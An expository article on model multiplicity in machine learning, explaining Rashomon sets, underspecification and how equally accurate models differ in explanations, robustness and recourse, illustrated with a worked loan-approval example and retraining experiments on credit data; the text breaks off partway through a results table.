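# Model multiplicity: equally accurate models that differ in explanations, robustness and recourse

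## How equally accurate models can differ: definitions and a small example

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. A bank may fit one to old loans and use it to score new applicants. Developers usually set some examples aside, test each candidate model on them, and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Very often, several candidates make almost the same number of errors. Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that meet the same performance standard but differ in some behaviour that matters. Two such models may give the same person different decisions. They may also agree on the decision but differ in the reasons an explanation method produces for it, in how small a change to the input would overturn it, or in what a rejected person would have to do to get a different one.

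The phenomenon is usually called the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses tell a court very different stories about the same incident (Breiman 2001, *Statistical Modeling*). Breiman's simplest illustration is a regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and many of them typically come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three equations whose errors are that close together. They use fourteen different variables in total, and each would lead a reader to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another.

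Breiman found the same effect in other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from new random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman was criticizing the habit of fitting one model, checking that it fits, and then drawing conclusions about nature from it. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman did not claim to be the first to notice the problem, and that he quoted a 1989 warning by the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder that data often support several models almost equally.

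### The Rashomon set and model multiplicity

"Almost equally" needs a number before anyone can count models. Later work supplies it through a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, such as the share of cases it gets wrong. Write F for the class of models under consideration (all decision trees up to a certain depth, say), L(f) for the loss of a model f, and L* for the lowest loss that any model in F attains. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

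R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε },

or all models in the class whose loss is within ε of the best model's loss. Both Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, and Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, use this form. An earlier version, from Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measures the tolerance from a reference model instead. The reference may be a rule already in use, such as a flowchart for predicting the severity of injuries in an emergency room. Fisher and colleagues also kept apart a population version of the set, which uses expected loss over the whole population, and an empirical version, which uses loss on the sample in hand.

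The word "empirical" has since gained another meaning. For most model classes, nobody can list every model in the Rashomon set, so researchers train some number of models, keep those that perform well enough, and call these the empirical Rashomon set, as *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) does. The range of behaviour measured across a few dozen trained models is only a lower bound on the range across the full set.

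The Rashomon set captures the sense in which models are equal and leaves open how they differ. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, put both into one definition, which compares two models, h₁ and h₂:

- On every chosen performance measure, the difference between the two models stays within that measure's tolerance. For accuracy the difference is |Acc(h₁) − Acc(h₂)|.
- On a chosen measure of behaviour, the difference between them exceeds a separate threshold.

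The same pair of conditions had already appeared in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024). The familiar special cases come from choosing a particular behavioural measure. Similarly accurate models show predictive multiplicity when their predictions for the same input differ, and explanatory multiplicity when the explanations derived from them for that input differ. The definition also allows many other measures, such as fairness, model complexity and performance on unfamiliar data. It is broader than much earlier formal work, which tended to fix one model class and one prepared dataset and to judge equality by loss alone.

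Ganesh and colleagues wanted the wider definition partly because of what they found in the literature. They searched two bibliographic databases for "rashomon", "model multiplicity" and "set of good models", covering work up to 31 December 2024. After removing duplicates they had 339 papers, and they kept the 80 that engaged with the subject in depth. Of those 80, 35% covered predictive multiplicity and about 24% covered some form other than predictions and explanations. A paper could count under more than one heading. The search terms probably lower the figures for robustness and recourse, since researchers in those areas often use other words for the same phenomenon. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed work that uses different terms.

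### Underspecification

Developers can reach equally good models by comparing a random forest with a logistic regression, by trying one network with different settings, or by changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Underspecification means that one fixed training pipeline can return many equally accurate models, for example when only the seed changes. The standard account is by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They hold the model specification and the training data constant and ask whether the pipeline can still return models that perform alike on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They show this mainly by changing the seed, though they also count step-size schedules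 and methods of setting the starting weights among the arbitrary choices.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, compare this with Breiman's Rashomon effect, which is more general because it also covers models of different classes and with different settings. The distinction affects what an experiment can establish. If an explanation changes when a developer replaces a random forest with a neural network, a defender of either model can reply that the methods differ and that there may be good grounds for preferring one. Nobody can make that reply if the explanation changes with the seed, since there are no grounds for preferring seed 7 to seed 8. However, an experiment that varies only the seed covers only a small part of the Rashomon set.

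Even the random seed controls several sources of variation at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated them by training pools of 100 networks in which only the starting weights varied, or only the order of the data, or only dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than varying the data order or dropout, but those models disagreed more about individual predictions. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ.

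### Explanations, recourse and robustness

A feature attribution explains a model's output by giving each input feature a signed share of it. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, which comes from coalitional game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built it into an explanation method called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To compute the Shapley value for income, one takes each subset of the other features, compares the model's output with and without income added, and averages the differences so that every subset size carries equal weight. "Without income" usually means that the person's income is replaced with values drawn from a reference population. For a model that adds up weighted features, each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the person's value minus the average (*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*,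 2025). Brunet and colleagues call explanations contradicting when two approximately equivalent models give the same feature opposite signs for the same person.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would receive a different decision from the model. For example, a bank's model might have approved a rejected application if the applicant had £3,000 more in savings. Recourse is a change a person could make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. A counterfactual that lowers the applicant's age by ten years may describe the model correctly, but it is useless as recourse. Researchers generally look for changes that take little effort, and *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) includes this aim in its description of the task. A recommended change is valid for a given model if it obtains the favourable decision from that model, so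 a change can be valid for the model that produced it and invalid for that model's replacement.

Robustness is how well a model holds up under changes that should not matter. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps its predictions when inputs are changed slightly in the most damaging way. Attacking the model can reveal weaknesses but cannot rule them out, because a stronger attack may exist. Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which a verifier, a program that analyzes the model mathematically, proves that no change within a set size alters the prediction. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs that differ from the training distribution in a chosen way. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that compare performance across subgroups, that shift the whole test set (by adding noise to images, for instance), and that alter single inputs to check whether the output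 changes when it should not.

Explanations, robustness and recourse all depend on the shape of the model near one person's data, whereas accuracy is measured over everyone. Brunet and colleagues separate three local properties: the model's output at that point, its slope there, and the position of the nearest decision boundary, where the decision flips. The output determines the prediction, the slope is closely tied to many attributions, and the boundary determines recourse and resistance to small changes. These properties can vary independently, so models that give a person the same prediction may still differ in attributions, recourse and robustness.

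### Three rules for one loan

An example small enough to check by hand shows this happening. A bank knows two things about each applicant, income and savings. It records both on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation, and both follow a normal distribution. Their correlation is 0.99, so people with high incomes nearly always have high savings. Parikh uses a similar pair of predictors to show that regressions can lean on either one and fit almost equally well. Here, applicants repay a loan exactly when their income and savings sum to at least 0, and the bank considers three rules:

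- Rule A: approve if income is at least 0.
- Rule B: approve if savings are at least 0.
- Rule C: approve if the sum is at least 0.

Rule C is always right. Rules A and B are each right for 97.7% of people. When A and B agree, both are correct, because the sum of two numbers with the same sign also has that sign. They disagree on 4.5% of people. A is wrong in half of these cases and B in the other half, so they have no mistakes in common.

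Suppose an applicant has income −0.30 and savings −0.15. This combination is not unusual, since savings among people with that income average about −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.14. All three rules reject the application, so there is no predictive multiplicity for this applicant. The attributions below are Shapley values for the quantity that each rule compares with 0, and cost is straight-line distance.

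| Rule | Share due to income | Share due to savings | Distance to boundary | Cheapest recourse | Rules that then approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | Income +0.30 | A |
| B | 0 | −0.15 | 0.15 | Savings +0.15 | B |
| C | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.318 | Both +0.225 | B and C |

The explanations conflict. Under Rule A the rejection is due entirely to income, under Rule B entirely to savings, and under Rule C to both. But part of this conflict depends on the attribution method. The table uses interventional Shapley values, which fill in a missing feature without regard to the known features. Observational, or conditional, Shapley values instead fill it in with what one would expect given the known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the explanation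 should be faithful to the model or to the data.

With a correlation of 0.99, switching to the conditional version changes the explanations drastically. Rule A's −0.30 splits into about −0.23 for income and −0.07 for savings. Rule B's −0.15 splits into −0.1485 for income and −0.0015 for savings, although Rule B never uses income. This happens because an income of −0.30 predicts savings of about −0.30, and the applicant's actual savings are better than that. Income now accounts for most of the negative score under all three rules. The models' explanations look more alike, but the bank would tell a person it rejected for low savings that the problem was income.

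The rules also differ in robustness. A change of size 0.2 can flip the decision under Rule B, whose boundary is 0.15 away, but not under A or C. Because the boundaries are straight lines, the distance to a boundary proves that no smaller change can flip the decision, so we can calculate certified robustness for the whole population. At size 0.2, it is 84.1% for Rule A, 84.1% for Rule B and 88.7% for Rule C. A and B tie again, and again they differ for individuals, because the people close to one boundary are not all close to the other.

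Recourse probably matters most to the applicant. Suppose the bank uses Rule A and advises the smallest change that would lead to approval, raising income by 0.30. The applicant does so and moves to (0, −0.15), which Rule A approves. But if the bank has meanwhile switched to Rule B or Rule C, the applicant is rejected again, because savings and the sum are both still below 0. Advice based on the perfectly accurate rule is not safe either, because the smallest change that satisfies it leaves income at −0.075, which Rule A rejects. A somewhat larger change satisfies all three rules.

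### What counts as equally good

Whether these three rules belong in the same Rashomon set depends on choices that the data do not determine, most obviously the tolerance. Measured from Rule C, with loss as the share of wrong decisions, a tolerance of 0.01 leaves C alone in the set, and a tolerance of 0.03 adds A and B. A tolerance of 0.05 also adds an odder rule, which approves applicants if three times income minus savings is at least 0. This rule is 95.5% accurate and also rejects the applicant, but under it the low savings count in the applicant's favour, with a share of +0.15. Rules B and C give savings a share of −0.15, so raising the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.05 introduces a contradicting explanation in Brunet and colleagues' sense.

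The same tolerance can also admit very different numbers of models on different datasets. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that lists near-optimal decision trees in order of quality, with the tolerance expressed as a proportion of the best tree's score. With trees of depth at most four, a tolerance of 0.16 was needed to obtain ten trees on a thyroid disease dataset, but the same tolerance produced over a million on another dataset. A proportional tolerance also cannot admit any worse model when the best loss is zero, as it is in the loan example, so even a very large one would exclude Rule A and Rule B.

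Real models rarely have identical scores, like the two at 97.7%. Parikh cites three models for a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO, compared by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The random forest scored 0.757, the neural network 0.792 and the logistic regression 0.801. Parikh calls these comparable, which is true with a tolerance of 0.05, but a tolerance of 0.01 excludes the random forest.

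The performance measure matters as much as the tolerance. Suppose the bank also requires certified robustness to agree within three percentage points, as Ganesh and colleagues' definition allows. Rules A and B still count as equally good, but C no longer matches them because its certified robustness is more than three points higher. The definition can also give different results from the standard Rashomon set. It compares models in pairs, so A and B count as equally good at a tolerance of zero, whatever C achieves. The standard Rashomon set compares each model with the best one, so it includes neither A nor B until the tolerance reaches 0.023.

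Which models count as equally accurate can also depend on the data used to measure them. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that some definitions measure performance on the training data and others on unseen data. In a test sample of 1,000 people, sampling error alone would typically make Rules A and B differ by around 0.7 percentage points, and a bank with a very tight tolerance would discard one of them because of it. Albini and colleagues describe how forecasters avoid this with statistical tests that keep every model unless the data show that it is worse. These tests replace an arbitrary tolerance with an arbitrary significance level, but they adjust to the amount of evidence.

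The choice of model class also affects multiplicity, though less obviously. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists it with the evaluation dataset and the loss function as things the analyst may fix when defining the set. If the bank permits only single-feature rules, Rule C is excluded, A and B tie for best, and multiplicity exists at a tolerance of zero. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* instead uses a "competing set", a finite collection of similarly performing models that may come from different classes. This is closer to how companies choose models, but the result depends on which models someone thought to include.

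The behavioural half of the definition involves similar discretion. Rules A and B would count as showing predictive multiplicity under a threshold of 4% disagreement but not under one of 5%. The chosen measure can also miss a difference entirely. Albini and colleagues study models that forecast a series of future values, and they construct cases in which the disagreement at every time step is identical but the forecasts differ in shape, with some rising where others fall.

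## Theory: why accuracy does not settle explanations, robustness or recourse

A model can change completely for a few people with hardly any effect on its accuracy. If a developer rewrites a model only in a region of the input space that contains 0.1% of applicants, its accuracy can change by at most 0.1 percentage points, however much the explanations and recourse for those applicants change.

Brunet and colleagues observed that a model's output, slope and distance to the boundary can vary independently. This is easy to check with one feature, because a smooth curve exists for any combination of an applicant's negative score, the slope at that point, and the distance at which the score first reaches zero.

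Both arguments assume flexible models, and equally accurate models might differ less if they are simpler. Linear models are a good test of this because a linear model has the same slope everywhere and a few weights determine it completely.

### Near-optimal weights in a linear model

Let the model's score be w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, with every feature measured as a deviation from its average. The loss is the mean squared error, plus an optional penalty of α times the sum of the squared weights (this is ridge regression). Let w* be the weights with the lowest loss. The loss is a quadratic function of the weights and is flat at w*, so moving from w* to w raises it by exactly

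L(w) − L(w*) = (w − w*)ᵀ (Σ + αI) (w − w*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and I is the identity matrix. The Rashomon set consists of all weights for which the right-hand side is at most ε. Geometrically this is an ellipsoid with w* at its centre. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) contains a proof for ridge regression, and Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use the version without a penalty. Such exact descriptions are rare. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, called linear models with squared loss the only case in which computing the set is tractable, although programs can now also list near-optimal sparse decision trees.

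By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weight of feature k can move up to √(ε[(Σ + αI)⁻¹]ₖₖ) from its best value within the ellipsoid. Brunet and colleagues found that this distance is √(ε / (variance + α)) for a feature uncorrelated with the others. For two features with variance 1, correlation ρ and no penalty (α = 0), it is √(ε / (1 − ρ²)).

A feature's Shapley value here is its weight times the person's fixed value, so the attribution changes sign only if the weight does. Near-optimal models with contradictory explanations therefore exist whenever the best weight is smaller in absolute value than the half-width.

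The table shows this for the rejected applicant from the loan example, whose income is −0.30 and savings −0.15. Here the bank fits a regression score in which the best weights for income and savings are both 0.5, and rejects anyone with a negative score. The tolerance is 0.01, which is one percentage point of explained variance if the outcome has variance 1.

| Correlation of income and savings | Half-width | Near-optimal weights for income | Share of the applicant's score due to income |
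|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.27 to 0.73 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.21 to 1.21 | −0.36 to +0.06 |

At a correlation of 0.99, some near-optimal models count the applicant's low income in the applicant's favour. The most extreme has weights of −0.21 on income and 1.20 on savings.

Predictions vary little across the set. Without a penalty, a model's extra loss equals the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the best model, so no model in the set differs from the best one by more than 0.1 in root mean square. This applicant's score ranges from −0.33 to −0.12, and every near-optimal model rejects the application, but low income helped the applicant in some models and hurt in others.

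Recourse and robustness vary among the models inside the same ellipsoid. The best model has the same boundary as Rule C, 0.32 away from this applicant. Under the extreme model, the smallest change that would get the applicant approved is to raise savings by 0.095 and lower income by 0.017, a distance of 0.10. The best model would still reject the applicant after that change.

Brunet and colleagues conclude that sign reversals are a risk for features with low variance, features with weights near zero, and features that correlate strongly with others. Without a penalty, the effect of variance depends largely on the units in which the feature is measured. For an uncorrelated feature, a reversal is possible when the weight times the feature's standard deviation is below √ε (0.1 here). So the features at risk are those that contribute little to the prediction and those that another feature can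 replace. In a linear model, the risk is the same for everyone whose value of the feature differs from the average, whereas nonlinear models can contradict each other for one applicant and agree for another.

A penalty narrows the range. With α = 0.1, the half-width at a correlation of 0.99 falls from 0.71 to 0.22. But the penalty applies to large weights even in models that predict equally well, so the narrower range reflects a preference among models rather than new evidence about income.

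### Features that can stand in for each other

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, treat the case of interchangeable features without assuming a linear model. They study rankings of features by overall importance and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
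- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features.

If one good model relies more on income and another relies more on savings, no ranking of the two can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on savings. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

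The argument assumes that two equally accurate models can assign different importances to the same features. Caraker and colleagues prove that such models exist under symmetry. Suppose that exchanging income and savings would leave the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged, and that the model class allows the exchange. If a model gives the two features unequal importance, swapping their roles produces another model with exactly the same expected loss and the two importances exchanged.

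This gives opposite rankings without any loss of accuracy, but only if at least one of the best models treats the features unequally. Ridge regression has a single best model, which gives symmetric features equal weights, so opposite rankings appear only when the tolerance is above zero. Real features are also rarely interchangeable. If income and savings relate differently to repayment, symmetry no longer guarantees that equally accurate models rank them in opposite orders, and this has to be checked for the models at hand.

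Laberge and colleagues generated data in which two features, with a correlation of 0.75, play identical roles, and trained five neural networks on them. At a point where both features had the same value, four of the five networks gave the second feature more importance than the first. The exception had the second-lowest test error of the five. A majority vote would have shown a difference in importance that did not exist. Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only comparisons on which all near-optimal models agree, which leaves some pairs of features unranked.

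### The same decisions with different slopes

Many explanation methods for neural networks start from the gradient, the slope of the model's score with respect to each input. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that a classifier's decisions hardly constrain its gradient. (The paper's main proposal is a way of combining models to reduce such inconsistency.) Their proof starts from any classifier that approves or rejects, and from an unrelated function g that is continuous, piecewise differentiable, and bounded above and below. It then builds a new score as follows:

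1. Where the original classifier approves, take g and add a constant that lifts its lowest value just above zero.
2. Where the original classifier rejects, take g and subtract a constant that pushes its highest value just below zero.
3. Within a distance r of the decision boundary, multiply the result by d/r, where d is the distance to the boundary, so that the score passes continuously through zero.

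The new score has the same sign as the old one, so the decisions are the same. Adding a constant to g does not change its gradient, so the new score has the same gradient as g outside the narrow band around the boundary.

We can apply the construction to Rule A from the loan example, which approves anyone whose income is at least 0. Let g be minus the applicant's savings, with savings between −3 and 3. Everyone Rule A approves then gets a score of 3.1 − savings, and everyone it rejects gets −3.1 − savings. Our applicant lies outside the band of r = 0.1 and has a score of −2.95. The gradient attributes nothing to income, although income is the only feature that affects the decision, and it implies that more savings would lower the score.

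As printed, the theorem states that one classifier works for every band width, but the proof builds a different classifier for each width. The band can be arbitrarily narrow, but a continuous score generally needs one. Black and colleagues also argue that a network of ReLU units, the most common kind, could compute the new score, but a finite ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions, so in general it could only approximate that score.

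The most important condition is that the construction preserves decisions but not scores. The new classifier has the same error rate as the old one, but it could do much worse on a loss that depends on predicted probabilities. Black and colleagues therefore write only that the theorem "points to the possibility" that models of similar quality have very different gradients. Gradients can differ greatly even when models do almost equally well on a score-based loss. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000 × savings) to a model changes no score by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. This example does not show whether ordinary training produces such models.

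The result also applies only to some kinds of explanation. Two classifiers that make the same decision at every point have the same boundaries, so they have the same counterfactuals and recourse, and the same small changes overturn their decisions. The result only partly applies to Shapley values, because they compare the applicant with other people, some of whom are across the boundary. For the score built from Rule A, ignoring the narrow band, the applicant's Shapley values are −3.1 for income and +0.15 for savings. These values correctly show income as the main reason for the rejection, but the value for savings is positive even though Rule A does not use savings.

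### Attacks carried over from another model

For recourse and robustness to differ, the boundaries themselves have to differ. Hsu and colleagues calculate what happens when someone designs an attack against one linear classifier and uses it on another. Let y be the true label, +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right, and if the weights have length 1 it equals the distance to the boundary. The most damaging change of size η against a classifier with weights ŵ moves the input directly along those weights in the wrong direction:

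x′ = x − ηy ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

Now insert x′ into the margin of the other classifier, w. Since y² = 1,

y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − η‖w‖ cos(w, ŵ).

If w has length 1, the attack cuts the other model's margin by η times the cosine of the angle between the two models' weights. The attack has its full effect at 0°, half at 60° and none at 90°. At larger angles, it increases the other model's margin.

In the loan example, Rule A uses only income and Rule B uses only savings, so their weights are at right angles. Rule C uses the sum of the two, so its weights are at 45° to both. An attack of size 0.2 on Rule A raises its error rate from 2.3% to 15.9%. On the same altered applications, Rule C's error rate rises from 0 to 8.0%, while Rule B's stays at 2.3%. Rule B is therefore more accurate than Rule C on the altered applications, even though it is less accurate on the original ones.

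Rule B is still vulnerable to attacks designed for it. The formula concerns attacks carried over from another model, and an attack of size 0.2 designed for Rule B raises its error rate to 15.9% as well. A direct attack cuts the margin of every linear model with weights of length 1 by the full η. Hsu and colleagues' claim that models at a greater angle to the best one "are more robust to adversarial attacks" holds only for attacks aimed at the best model. An attacker who knows both rules can also change income and savings together, which cuts both margins by 0.14. Hsu and colleagues claim no guarantee against attackers who adapt.

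The result is useful to an organization that discovers an attack and wants to switch to another model it already has. Hsu and colleagues call this reactive robustness, and they also test it on decision trees. They show that, for any kind of classifier, two models' error rates on the attacked inputs differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree, so switching to a model that makes the same decisions on those inputs does not reduce the error rate.

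The protection a Rashomon set offers against transferred attacks therefore depends on its shape. In the regression example with uncorrelated features, no near-optimal model is more than about 8° from the best one, so at least 99% of an attack's effect carries over. At a correlation of 0.99, the angle reaches 55° and only 58% carries over. In this example, the variation among models that makes their explanations contradict each other also makes attacks harder to transfer. But near-optimal models may differ only by a parallel shift of the boundary, as Hsu and colleagues point out, and then attacks transfer in full. Recourse would still change, because the shift alters everyone's distance to approval.

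### Which causes more data can remove

Parikh sorts the causes of multiplicity into statistical, structural and procedural ones. More data removes only the statistical causes, which are finite samples and noise. With little data, a worse model can by chance look as good as the best one. In the regression example, the usual confidence region for the weights is the same ellipsoid, with a tolerance proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of records. Quadrupling the number of records halves the ellipsoid's width in every direction. If the features have a correlation of 0.99, the bank needs about 50 times as many records to determine the weight of income as precisely as it could if they were uncorrelated.

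But this assumes that the tolerance shrinks as the data grow. The half-width formula does not depend on sample size, so a bank that keeps its tolerance at 0.01 would still accept weights from −0.21 to 1.21 with unlimited data. It would know the best weights exactly but still choose to accept slightly worse models. Parikh's statement that statistical multiplicity vanishes is about models that we cannot tell apart using the data, so it does not imply that a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance shrinks to one model.

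Noise can also act indirectly. Parikh describes an argument by Semenova and colleagues that noisy outcomes widen the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Developers respond by choosing simpler model classes, where a larger share of the models tends to be near-optimal.

Structural causes lie in the learning problem itself. The loss may have several equally low minima, or the data may lack a variable that would decide between explanations. In Parikh's clearest example, from causal inference, an unmeasured factor influences both who receives a treatment and how they fare. Observational data can then only place the treatment's average effect within an interval, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow it. In the loan example, a correlation of exactly 1 would cause a similar problem by making the half-width infinite. The gradient construction is also structural, because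 no number of approve-or-reject labels determines the slope of the score.

Some structural multiplicity is harmless. Reordering the k units in a layer of a neural network gives k! different settings of the weights, as Parikh notes, but they all compute the same function, so this is not model multiplicity in the sense used here.

Procedural causes of multiplicity are choices and limitations in how developers search for a model. Training may stop early or depend on its starting point, and a restricted model class may exclude the best model and leave many similar approximations to it. The lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, tends to arbitrarily keep one of several correlated features. Better optimization or a wider model class could remove some of this multiplicity, but more data may not.

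The categories are difficult to apply to a particular case. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, retrained networks behaved differently. Parikh cites this as evidence of both non-convexity, a structural cause, and optimizer limitations, a procedural one. A better optimizer would help if training misses a single best model, but not if there are many equally good minima. Parikh acknowledges that separating the two causes would require knowing what perfect optimization would have found.

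### Multiplicity, uncertainty and variance

Data scientists already measure how unsure a model is about a case. In the formal comparison by Ganesh and colleagues, predictive multiplicity differs from this uncertainty in covering fewer models. They define prediction uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction over all models in the class, weighted by how probable each model is given the data. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even chance. They define predictive multiplicity the same way, but average only over the Rashomon set, which contains the models that a developer might plausibly deploy.

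The restriction to good models is a real difference, but entropy is a poor measure of disagreement. If every good model gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying, the entropy is 1 bit although no two models disagree. It is also 1 bit if half the models predict 90% and the other half 10%. Brunet and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual models from this total, giving 0 bits in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Ganesh and colleagues also give a version based on the variance of predictions across the Rashomon set, which distinguishes the two cases too.

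Even a good measure of how much models' predictions disagree does not show how much their explanations disagree. In the regression example, the scores for one applicant stayed within about 0.11 of the best model's score while the attribution for income changed sign. Conversely, adding a constant to a model's score may change its decisions but leaves every slope and Shapley value unchanged. In experiments on credit and insurance data, Brunet and colleagues likewise found no consistent relationship between epistemic uncertainty and disagreement in explanations.

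In the bias-variance decomposition of error, variance is how much a training procedure's predictions change when the training data change. Ganesh and colleagues contrast this with multiplicity, which compares different models that fit the same data. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Black and colleagues also compute a variance over random seeds. A clearer difference is that variance depends on which models a procedure returns. Least squares with correlated but not identical features always returns the same weights for the same data, so it has no variance across seeds, even though the ellipsoid of near-optimal alternatives still exists.

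Changing a few records in a dataset can also change the single best model completely, while the collection of good models stays much the same. Hsu and colleagues prove that, when the loss is the error rate and two datasets of n records differ in at most K of them, every model in the Rashomon set for one is in the set for the other once the tolerance rises by 2K/n. For example, replacing five records out of 1,000 raises the required tolerance by at most 0.01.

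Explanations can also vary when the model stays the same. Exact Shapley values usually take too much computation, so software estimates them by random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes cases in which the dominant factors change between runs although the model and its prediction stay fixed. The paper uses "explanation multiplicity" for both this effect and differences between retrained models. Researchers studying explanatory multiplicity have to control the sampling, or they will attribute noise in the explanation software to the models.

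### How large the differences are in trained models

Proofs of this kind show which differences are possible among equally accurate models, but not how large the differences are among the models developers actually train. The half-widths in the regression example describe the most extreme members of the Rashomon set. At a correlation of 0.99, about 9% of near-optimal models would have a negative weight on income if they were spread evenly over the ellipse. Training does not sample the ellipse evenly, so the real share could be much lower or higher.

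Caraker and colleagues analyze gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. In their idealized version, the first feature chosen from a group with correlation ρ ends up 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as each of the others. At a correlation of 0.95, this formula predicts a ratio of 10.3. When they trained boosted trees and counted how often each feature was used, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula predicts 1.1, which is below the measured ratios of 1.2 to 2.2. They advise treating such bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

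Brunet and colleagues describe their theory as limited to a simple linear class. They have no counterpart to the ellipsoid for neural networks, the models for which explanations are most in demand, so they measure the differences by retraining.

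## Retraining experiments on explanations

Retraining experiments measure how much explanations differ among the models that training produces. Researchers train many models for one task, keep those of similar accuracy, and use the same method to explain each model's predictions on the same inputs. They compare the explanations pair by pair. The share of pairs whose explanations differ estimates the chance that a person's explanation would change if the developer swapped one model for another of similar accuracy.

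### Credit and insurance models

Brunet and colleagues ran this experiment on three public datasets. The models predicted whether a credit card holder would miss a payment (UCI Credit Card), whether a borrower would fall seriously behind (Give Me Some Credit), and whether a driver would file an insurance claim (Porto Seguro's Safe Driver Prediction). For each dataset they built two sets of similarly good models:

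- For the mixed set, they tried 408 configurations, each a combination of a model type and training settings. The types were logistic regression, a plain neural network, and a ResNet (a network with shortcut connections between its layers). They trained each configuration with three seeds, which gave 1,224 models, and kept the 36 with the highest AUC on validation data.
- For the seed-only set, they took the configuration with the best average AUC and trained it 100 times on the same data. Only the starting weights and the order of the data varied.

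They chose the 36 mixed models by rank (the top 3%), not by a fixed tolerance, so the gap between the best and the worst may differ across datasets. They checked on separate data that no model in either set performed unusually badly. For a small synthetic task, they give the range of validation accuracies, which was 93.3% to 93.6% for the best 3% of 200 networks. On the real datasets, the models were less alike in their decisions than in their overall scores. When the lender accepted half of all applicants, two models from the same set disagreed on 4.35% to 12.7% of people, depending on the dataset and the set of models.

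The models in the mixed set differ in type and settings, but their seeds also determined how the data were split between training and validation. Some models may therefore have reached the top 36 partly because their validation data were easy.

Brunet and colleagues then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model. They did this with two references for filling in missing features, the average applicant and a sample of 100 people from the training data. A positive value means the feature raises the person's predicted risk.

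### Measuring disagreement and contradiction

People who receive explanations usually see only the few largest contributions, so the comparison uses each explanation's top k features by size. An example from Brunet and colleagues, with illustrative feature names, shows how their two main measures work:

| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing credit lines | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | +0.7 | +0.8 |
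| Income | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Age | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Signed-set disagreement is 1 if the two top-k lists differ in any feature or sign, and 0 otherwise. Order within the lists does not matter. With k = 1, the disagreement is 1, because the top feature is income for Model 1 and missed payments for Model 2. With k = 2, it is 0, because both lists contain missed payments as raising the risk and income as lowering it. With k = 3, it is 1 again, because existing credit lines enter both lists with opposite signs.

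Contradiction is 1 if any feature in either top-k list has opposite signs in the two explanations. In the example, a contradiction first appears at k = 3. Every contradiction is also a signed-set disagreement, but many such disagreements involve no contradiction.

Averaged over all pairs of models and all 1,000 people, the results were as follows, in percent:

| Dataset | Reference | Top-3 disagreement, mixed | Top-3 disagreement, seed-only | Top-5 contradiction, mixed | Top-5 contradiction, seed-only |
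|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | Average applicant | 83.5 | 72.1 | 62.7 | 20.1 |
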